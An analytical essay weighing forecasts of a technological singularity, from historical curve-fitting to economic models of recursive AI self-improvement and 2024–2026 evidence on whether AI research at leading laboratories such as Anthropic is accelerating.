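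Suppose a historian picks events from 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years ago. Each gap is half as long as the one before, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many events would fall between 50 years ago and today. The pattern arises because the dates are counted back from today and people remember more of the recent past than of the remote past. A historian in 1800 would probably have picked events that grew closer together as they approached 1800, and most of the recent ones would be missing from our list.

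Kelly makes the same point about ordinary charts of exponential growth. The curve looks nearly vertical at its right-hand end, so take-off always seems to be happening now. On a chart drawn ten years later, the same stretch looks flat. This is a fair criticism of anyone who identifies a singularity by how steep the curve looks. But Kelly goes too far when he treats every accelerating curve this way, because a true hyperbola has its pole at a fixed date, and redrawing the chart does not move it.

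Any curve that seems to point to infinity can be tested by fitting it again without the last few decades of data and checking whether the predicted date moves. If the date always falls slightly after the last data point used, the singularity is one of Kelly's mirages. Von Foerster's date, by his own account, would have passed this test for centuries. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence against a forecast, but passing it only means that the forecast hasn't been ruled out.

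The physicist Theodore Modis accepted that milestones could measure growing complexity, but he disputed the shape of the curve. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report that he found an S-curve to fit better than an exponential one. On his fit, complexity grew fastest in about 1990 and has grown more slowly since. He also criticised Kurzweil's evidence for a lack of scientific rigour. Modis modelled 28 milestones, and his result, like Kurzweil's, depends on which events are included and how much each one counts. Judging whether the pace has slowed since 1990, for example, requires deciding whether the World Wide Web was as big a step as the printing press. There is good reason to distrust both forecasts, because the same sort of list can support either a singularity within a few decades or a peak that has already passed.

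### Curves fitted to the progress of AI

More recently, Jin, Ni and colleagues fitted curves to AI itself in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025). They counted the running total of famous AI systems for each year from 1950 to 2023. AI has had three waves of enthusiasm separated by two slumps, so they modeled the total as the sum of three S-curves. In their fit, the first wave levels off at about 15 systems, the second adds about 63, and the third adds about 1,665. The third wave grows fastest in 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040 unless somebody makes a fundamental breakthrough. They conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

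The model explains 99.96 per cent of the variation in the total, but this is less impressive than it sounds because it has three adjustable numbers for every wave and one more for the starting level. Jin and colleagues also compared their three S-curves with a log-periodic power law, in which growth accelerates towards a critical date. Other researchers use that law to study financial bubbles. On a standard score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the S-curves got 168.55 and the power law got 168.88. The S-curves followed the small early numbers much better, but the score they used hardly separates a wave that is about to fade from one that is accelerating towards a crisis.

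The forecast slowdown also lies entirely outside the data. The records end in 2023, and the fitted midpoint of the third wave comes in the middle of 2024, so the ceiling of 1,665 systems is extrapolated from the first half of the curve, where an S-curve is hardest to tell from an exponential. A check against the number of AI papers published each year also gave a midpoint of about 2024, but those records stop in 2023 too, and they measure how busy the field is rather than what its systems can do. The count of famous systems doesn't measure ability either, since a model that won an Olympiad gold medal would add one to it, and so would a much weaker model that made the news.

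The history described in the paper also fits poorly with its conclusion. Each of the two earlier waves gave way to a larger one that had started before the old one ended. The paper predicts that a fourth wave will emerge quietly in the same way, but its formula has no term for it. The forecast of fading in 2040 therefore assumes that no new wave will come, which is the point in dispute.

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), a half-serious analysis by the programmer Cam Pedersen, examines five measures of AI progress: scores on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys, the gaps between major releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in models unexpectedly. Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to each, trying different dates for the pole.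 In four cases the fit kept improving as he moved the pole further into the future. A hyperbola with a very distant pole is practically a straight line, so these measures gave no sign of a singularity. Only the number of papers on emergence curved towards a definite date, which he calculated to the millisecond and which fell on a Tuesday in 2034.

Pedersen acknowledges that the date depends entirely on one series, and that the Copilot series had only two points, which a hyperbola can fit perfectly for any date. When a reader pointed out that three of the exam scores were wrong, he corrected them, and the date did not change by even a millisecond. He concludes that the machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them is growing along a hyperbola.

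The joke is only half right. Exam scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so they could never have headed for infinity. Pedersen also took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting a line to it, and a straight line through logarithms means exponential growth. His constant rate is therefore partly a result of how he prepared the data.

The pole in 2034 is doubtful for a different reason. Pedersen compared each hyperbola with a straight line but not with an exponential curve, which also bends upwards. A hyperbola fitted to something that grows by a steady 25 per cent a year will have a pole roughly eight years after the middle of the data, although the real curve has none. With more years of data, the pole moves later. So the count of papers may well be growing exponentially, and Pedersen's pole may be the mirage Kelly described. If somebody repeats the fit in 2030 and the pole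 is still in 2034, the result will deserve more attention.

### A broken loop and a possible new one

Population growth stopped following its hyperbolic trend, but that doesn't show that AI will do the same. The sceptical case in *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024) includes two other trends that disappointed people: airliners have become no faster in fifty years, and the hydrogen economy that seemed to be on its way two decades ago never arrived. These examples are a sound answer to Kurzweil's claim that exponential progress is a general rule of technology. They don't show that any particular technology will stall, and the essay recommends looking at each one in detail.

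The reason the population forecast failed leaves more room for a singularity than the failure alone suggests. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes a loop in which people had ideas, ideas produced food and wealth, and wealth produced more people. One link broke after the 1960s, when ideas went on producing wealth but wealth no longer brought a matching increase in people. AI might repair the loop, because a company can turn money into automated researchers without waiting for anyone to be born and educated. Alexander called the essay very speculative and credited most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano (SSC Podcast, 2019).

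*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, makes the same point in economic terms. In the models its author finds most plausible, new ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth requires a growing population. That would explain why growth has not sped up since 1880. But in the same models, growth becomes super-exponential if more output leads to more people, because the number of people having ideas then rises faster and faster. More than a century of steady growth is therefore no evidence against explosive growth if machines start to do the work of the people who have ideas.

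This helps believers answer the charge that history has refuted them, but it doesn't give them a date. The constants in von Foerster's formula reflect how quickly people raised children and spread ideas over two thousand years, not how quickly factories can make chips or how much a thousand automated researchers would discover. Roodman's 2047 has the same limitation, because for nearly all of the twelve thousand years in his data it took about two decades to produce a new adult. If AI does restart the loop, the explosion might come long before 2047, or never if the new loop is weak. *Some thoughts* reports that Roodman's model gives even odds of the world economy growing by 30 per cent a year or more by 2043, which is also a projection of the old loop.

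A new feedback loop driven by AI could also break at any of several steps. AI companies have to earn or borrow enough to buy more chips, the chips have to yield useful research, and the research has to produce models that are better at research. Von Foerster and his colleagues expected space to be the limit on population, and warned that their great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death. Instead, growth slowed because people had fewer children, a change they thought would need extraordinary effort. Investors might lose interest in AI, or governments might impose the sort of waiting period that Amodei proposes, while every technical trend was still rising. The best early sign that the population trend was failing was the growth rate, which fell below the hyperbolic curve twenty years before the total did. For AI, the comparable measure is how much improvement each doubling of research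 effort brings.

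## Whether self-improving AI would run away

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines. In one economic model of research, it may or may not follow, because each improvement can make the next one harder to find. The outcome depends on how much improvement each doubling of research effort brings, which is difficult to measure. The model also ignores how long each round of improvement takes.

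### When the technology does the research

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. If A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers, the speed of progress is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because people who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a research staff of fixed size would improve the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, the easy discoveries run out and the yearly percentage falls.

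*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that β is well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady progress in those industries has required ever more research. The eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity that Thorstad cites is an example.

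The equation changes when AI can do research as well as people can, as Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work one unit of compute (the calculating capacity of chips) can do. A company with an amount of compute C then has an AI workforce of L = CA, so better software gives it more researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives

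dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A has grown by λ because every gain in efficiency also enlarges the workforce. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If compute is fixed, this rate changes only with A. When λ is larger than β, the rate rises as A rises, and growth is hyperbolic. When the two are equal, growth is exponential. When β is larger, the rate falls as A rises, so AI keeps improving but more slowly than exponentially.

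A small difference between λ and β can determine whether doublings speed up or slow down. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. If the values are swapped, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, and the tenth takes about three and a half years.

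Most researchers express the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, a doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which then produces more than one further doubling. If r is below 1, the larger workforce produces less than one further doubling, and the process fades. In the two examples, r is 1.5 and 0.67. Ord uses the same letter for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which is 1.2 and 0.8 in those examples. Both versions of r exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values aren't otherwise comparable.

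So ideas can get harder to find without preventing a runaway. In semiconductors, research effort had to rise eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, a little over four doublings. At the rate of growth that Thorstad reports, the number of transistors on the best chips doubled about 21 times over the same period, which implies an r of about five. Progress in chips didn't run away, because people did most of the research and better chips don't produce more people.

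The model also describes something narrower than Good had in mind. Since A is efficiency, raising it allows more automated researchers to run, but they need not be any cleverer. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound, since automated researchers could also work on raising intelligence. But more copies help little if each copy is poor. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world.

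### Improvement comes in rounds

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, like interest that compounds at every instant. But a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the gain instead arrives only at the end of each year, the quantity is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It grows very fast but is finite on every date, and it would stay finite however steeply the gains increased.

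Ord proves that self-improvement reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if two conditions hold. The rounds of improvement must shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and their gains must add up without limit. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit, so infinity never arrives, however large the gains. If the rounds shorten fast enough, it is enough for each to add the same small amount.

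In Solomonoff's example, successive doublings of computer speed take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. This satisfies both conditions, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips. The first four doublings take as long as before and finish three months before year 4. The fifth takes three months, so at year 4 the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. Their speed still grows 16-fold each year after that, reaching 512 times the starting speed by year 5.

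Ord considers it very unlikely that anyone could make rounds of self-improvement arbitrarily short. A model can rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But this changes only a small part of the system, so the gains probably run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

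He therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if there is one, to go through several phases. At first people do the research, and AI improves exponentially at the pace they can manage. As AI takes over the work, the rounds of research get shorter and the growth rate rises, making growth super-exponential. Eventually the rounds can't get any shorter. If each one still improves AI by the same proportion, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than at first. In the last phase AI approaches a ceiling and growth levels off. That ceiling might be the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, which could be far below the limits of intelligence.

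Rising growth rates alone therefore do not show that growth is hyperbolic. If a measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after, it would be growing super-exponentially. But if that pattern continued, the measure would still be finite at every future date.

This is a strong argument against a mathematical singularity, but a much weaker one against a technological singularity. Ord himself isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. If automated research ran ten times as fast, with no change in the shape of the curve, people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year. The argument also doesn't establish how long the shortest round would be. If the minimum were three days instead of three months, Solomonoff's computers would double more than 120 times in the fifth year.

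### What the estimates of r are worth

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if efficiency has been improving at a steady rate, which is plausible but not well established. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort in two ways, and neither measure is very good.

They first counted published papers in computer vision, language processing and reinforcement learning. The central estimate of r was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language, where even the lower end of the 90 per cent range exceeded 1. Taken at face value, these figures favour a runaway. But a count of papers on language leaves out the computing used in the research and the ideas that came from other fields. The transformer, for example, relies on residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work on computer vision.

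The second measure used OpenAI's staff and spending on compute between 2022 and 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting the two by their shares of the cost gives a growth in research effort of about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r is just under 1. This measure leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outsiders. University research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise r.

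Both measures also assume that extra researchers can always keep working, but researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. If a company automated its researchers without buying more chips, the automated researchers would soon have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

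Ho and Whitfill estimate how much this matters from compute's share of research spending, which is about two-thirds. If companies spend efficiently, compute's contribution to progress is also about two-thirds and labour's is the remaining third, so a thousand times as many researchers with the same chips would produce only ten times the research effort. With compute fixed, the r that determines whether progress runs away is a third of the ordinary figure, which puts all their central estimates below 1.

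Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of the rate of software progress. The table combines each estimate with Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI's research effort, and shows how much the result depends on that rate.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | r if compute for experiments is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (first stage of training, small models) | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, largest models) | 0.80 | 0.27 |
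| 3-fold (first stage of training) | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.00 | 0.67 |

The table shows that the choice of a single input can move r from well below 1 to well above it. The spread is not a margin of error, because the estimates cover different periods and different parts of the process. The estimates in the last column are more consistent, but they assume that chips' share of spending reflects how much they contribute.

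That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu studied whether AI companies can replace compute with labour. If small experiments are good enough, the data suggest that they can. If experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, the same data suggest that labour and compute are of little use without each other, so extra researchers would eventually add nothing and a high r would not help. But companies may have relied on large experiments because they could afford them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for methods that work well at small scale, as university laboratories already do.

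Believers in a runaway also reply that the supply of chips needn't stay fixed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which AI designs better chips, and a wider one in which it also helps to produce more of them. It argues that these loops might cause an explosion even if software alone can't, and that the wider one is very likely to accelerate eventually. There is also a financial loop, in which a better model earns more money, which buys more chips. But Ord's analysis suggests that the loops that get round the shortage of compute also have some of the longest generation times, because factories and power stations take years to build. These loops also depend on local consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

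### Data as a second limit

Models also need data to learn from. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in *Transformer*, this matters least in mathematics and programming because checking an answer is easier than finding one. A model can write many problems, keep the solutions that pass and train its successor on them. Developers also build virtual environments in which a model can practise a task repeatedly, which is how AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours. Where answers are hard to check, today's models still need far more examples than a person does. According to the article, AI is unlikely to solve this problem without a new approach to learning.

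Better data may also account for some of the progress that people credit to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks most of that progress really came from data. If he is right, some of the past gains will be hard to repeat, because a company can clean up its collection of internet text only once. They also cite a contrary finding, that most algorithmic progress consists of getting more out of the same data.

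Automated researchers could produce some of the missing data. Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist now. That would remove a real limit wherever a computer can score the results, but it would help less with the work that concerns Reed, where judging success is the difficult part.

The most likely consequence is lopsided growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to be part of the loop, so AI could rapidly get better at making algorithms efficient while improving slowly at jobs that nobody can score. They don't regard this as certain, because a narrow system might discover a way of learning from few examples, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress.

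Even the narrow loop might produce only a spurt, in which a laboratory makes spectacular gains for a year and then slows down again. If half the cost of training a model came from a process that AI couldn't improve, AI could cut the total cost only by half, even if it made the rest free. Some components also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as fast.

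### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by tracing the feedback loop through one cycle. More efficient software produces more capable models, which add to the research effort, and the extra effort makes software more efficient. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of these three links, and it must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate without more people or chips.

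They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging by past models, doubling training efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. They set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The loop would therefore sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubled research effort, which is an increase of about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

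The real figure comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude quadruples their productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56.

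A loop of that strength would speed up progress but not run away. One doubling of efficiency leads to about half of another, which leads to about a third of a doubling, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings. Self-improvement would more than double the effect of whatever people and chips contributed, but progress would slow if their contribution stopped growing.

The fourfold gain is the weakest number in the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and note that work done by people is only part of research. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those workers weren't all AI researchers, but their answers would put the increase at 2 to 4 per cent per point. The loop would then have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself, which overlaps with Naam's estimate of five to ten times.

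The conclusion reverses if software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold and nothing else in the calculation changes. In that case r rises to about 2.1, so the loop needs only about 7 per cent per point, and 9 per cent is enough. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which lowers r again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

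The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the recent figure may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests the same. The loop was probably too weak to sustain itself over the period they studied, but that doesn't mean it will be too weak in 2027. Forecasts of the date are just as fragile because, as *Quickly, There's No Time* observes, a small change in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date of an event greatly.

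Naam replies that diminishing returns occur at every step and won't disappear when AI works without supervision. He distinguishes a runaway to superintelligence from AI that makes people more productive and AI that works increasingly on its own. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive at some point, but thinks a runaway would need a major conceptual breakthrough. He also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

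Naam's second essay on crowding, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, compares experiments on groups of AI agents with the assumptions in models that predict an explosion. Adding agents often solves a problem sooner, but it does much less to help the group solve harder problems, and that benefit may stop growing altogether. If so, λ is low for AI labour, and a million copies of a model accomplish far less than a million times as much as one copy. Noahpinion's introduction mentions a possible counterexample, OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which many people credit to a large group of agents. One success doesn't show that such groups can make breakthroughs repeatedly, but Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like.

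One small experiment supports him. METR asked an AI agent to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. People who had worked on this task estimated that human labour cost about 2,500 dollars for each 1 per cent gain. The agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress almost stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where the low ones go first. However, the result comes from a single run, and a better model might find improvements that this agent missed.

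The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from spending. According to Noahpinion, they fitted a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. A higher β does lower r, but a β above zero doesn't settle whether an explosion would happen, as the example of semiconductors shows. Their finding that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last doesn't settle it either. On a scale like the ECI, every 4.5 points require another doubling of efficiency or compute, so each point would get more expensive even if r stayed the same.

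### Experiments that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill believe that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and past records, and that the best next step is to run experiments. One is to randomly assign research teams different amounts of compute and measure how much each team improves the software. Another is to test whether methods discovered on small models still work on large ones. If they usually do, automated researchers could make progress with small experiments, and a shortage of chips would matter less. A third is to measure how much past improvement came from data, for instance by training models with old methods on new data and with new methods on old data.

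Cunningham and colleagues want a trial that measures how a more capable model affects research, which is the link they know least about. A company could randomly assign its newest model to some teams and the previous one to others, then compare their results after a few months. They would also like companies to randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get, to see how far one can replace the other. That would be expensive, so as a substitute they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would only be opinions, but they would help show which input is holding research back.

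Companies could also publish figures they already have. Outsiders have little information about the compute used to train models since 2024, and almost none about how much laboratories spend on running AI researchers. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report the generation time, especially for the main stages of training, because growth can approach a mathematical singularity only if the rounds keep getting shorter.

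Only a few companies could run the most informative tests, because checking a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model. Suppose one of them gave half its teams ten times as many AI researchers but no extra chips. If Ho and Whitfill's figures are right, those teams would have a little over twice the effective research effort of the others. If they had close to ten times as much, neither chips nor crowding would be much of a limit, and the higher values of r would be more believable. If the extra researchers made almost no difference, automating research would not be enough to start a runaway at that company. The company would have to repeat the test with each new model because, as Ord warns, it can't tell from the strength of the loop at one moment whether the loop will run away later.

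## Whether AI progress is continuing and speeding up

Outsiders can't run the experiments that would measure the self-improvement loop directly, but they can look at how fast the models have improved. AI progress is continuing. Steady growth also produces new records, so only a rising rate of progress would be evidence for a singularity.

The rate of progress can also rise once and then stop rising, as when a company adopts a better training method, doubles its pace and stays at the new pace. In an intelligence explosion, each increase in pace would cause another. Much of the argument in November 2026 was about which of these had happened at Anthropic.

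### The public record since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most useful public record because it can still measure progress after models master one of its benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year. So the rate nearly doubled in 2024 and has been roughly steady since. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, links the speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by trial and reward to work through a problem before answering.

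METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the estimated task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to METR's January 2026 figures, it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The essay *METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must happen: models will exhaust such tests without becoming AGI, the fast pace will slow markedly in 2026 or 2027, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s.

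Models have since come close to the limit of what METR's test can measure. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers higher values unreliable with its present tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks long enough for the model to fail, and it has few. The problem was already apparent in December 2025, when, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR estimated that model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes but with an upper limit of over 20 hours, which it attributed to limited data. In March 2026 METR also corrected its statistical method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. The correction matters less, because it amounts to less than six weeks of progress at a doubling time of four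 months. The horizons therefore show that progress continued into 2026, but not whether it sped up again.

AI systems exhaust tests with a maximum score even faster. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported that the best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10 to about 25 per cent since January. FrontierMath is a set of problems that take mathematicians hours or days. The best score on its hardest section, Tier 4, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of that section, and Epoch declared it exhausted.

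A rise from 5 to 98 per cent in fourteen months can come from steady improvement as well as from acceleration. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical problem grow by the same factor every month. Its scores at five equally spaced dates would be 5, 22, 59, 89 and 98 per cent. The middle of this curve looks like a breakthrough and the end looks like a slowdown, although the odds grow at a constant rate throughout.

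### What depends on the scale

Toby Ord uses chess to show that the same progress can be linear on one measure, ratings, and exponential on another, the odds of winning. Both descriptions are correct, so the claim that "AI progress is exponential" means little without a stated scale.

His other example is the time horizon, which can become infinite if a model becomes perfectly reliable. A model with a 10 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work would complete a 6.6-hour task about half the time, so its horizon is about 6.6 hours. If the chance falls to 1 per cent, the horizon rises to 69 hours, and at 0.1 per cent it is 693 hours. If the chance falls to zero, the horizon is infinite. A chart of this model's horizon would have a mathematical singularity on the day it stopped making mistakes, even though the model would be only slightly more reliable in practice than it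 was before.

Real models don't have a constant chance of failure per hour. If they did, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would have an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes, but The Decoder gives only 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. This is probably because the model can't do some fairly short tasks but can handle some very long ones. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore more useful to people who want to hand over work without checking it, although even that allows one failure in five.

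The ECI is similarly ambiguous, because the same progress looks linear when plotted as a score and exponential when plotted as effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Each doubling of training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so a steady rise of 15 points a year represents a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute.

The 2024 break in the trend and the later one at Anthropic, if real, are better evidence about the rate of progress than the general shape of any curve. Changing the scale smoothly can bend a straight line into a curve, but it can't add or remove a sudden change in slope. If a company's progress doubles in speed from one month to the next, it doubles on all of these scales.

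### Whether the inputs can keep growing

The steady rise in the ECI is about what one would expect from the growth of its inputs. OpenAI's compute grows 3.7-fold a year and software efficiency grows threefold, so effective compute grows elevenfold, or nearly 16 points on the index. This is a crude check, since OpenAI isn't the whole industry and uses much of its compute for things other than training. Still, the public trend can be explained without a self-improvement loop.

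If compute stopped growing while software kept improving threefold a year, the index would rise by only about 7 points a year, and probably less, because researchers need chips for their experiments. The present pace therefore depends on compute continuing to grow. Another five years of growth at 3.7-fold a year would require almost 700 times as much compute as today. Better chips would supply part of that, but the rest would have to come from more chips, buildings and electricity.

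Companies' debt for advanced computing has grown fivefold since 2023, and another fivefold increase would bring it to 3.4 trillion dollars. Lenders might agree to that if AI earns enough. Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly, because power stations and grid connections take years to build, and local opposition has already stopped some data centres. A slowdown in compute growth within the next few years is quite possible, and AI progress would slow with it unless software improved faster.

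There is some evidence that better software can drive progress without more compute. Bengio and colleagues observed that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs. But when Anthropic's Mythos did unusually well in the spring of 2026, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cause might be a jump in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. He suggested also watching the price of compute. If algorithms improve quickly while chips stay scarce, each chip can do more valuable work, so companies should bid up the price. In May he thought prices might be starting to rise, but that it was too early to call an acceleration.

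### Signs from inside the laboratories up to September

Companies finish the research behind a model months before outsiders can test it, so evidence from inside the companies should show an acceleration before public scores do. Until the autumn of 2026, most of that internal evidence showed no acceleration.

In September, Naam pointed to OpenAI's tests of its models on tasks from the company's own research. Through July 2026, the 80 per cent horizon on those tasks was only about 15 minutes, and he saw no upward trend. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI was already replacing OpenAI's researchers, but weaker evidence against a speed-up, since a researcher who can hand over one short job after another may still get far more done.

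Researchers have also tried to measure the speed-up directly. In February METR (2026) updated an experiment in which experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI and others without it. In early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. When some of the same programmers took part again later, AI shortened their tasks by about 18 per cent, although the uncertainty ranged from 38 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer. AI shortened new recruits' tasks by only 4 per cent. METR thought the true benefit could be much larger, because the experiment tended to miss the programmers and tasks that gained most from AI.

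People's own estimates are higher. In a survey published in May, technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and, by their median estimate, three times as fast. Value can rise less than speed because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. The respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These estimates rise steadily, with no sign that the respondents expected an explosion.

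In the spring, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos had made them four times as productive. Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, examined the claim in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, it means that Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely. In May METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of its staff in a risk report, citing the small sample, the wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

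In its formal assessments in August and September, Anthropic still did not find a sustained doubling of its pace. Two months later, an outside investigation came close to finding one.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside study of how AI affects the work of a leading laboratory. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and compute, staffing figures and forecasts for future models. They also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees.

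The main public evidence is a chart of scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models by date and found that since about October 2025 they have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking everything into account, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

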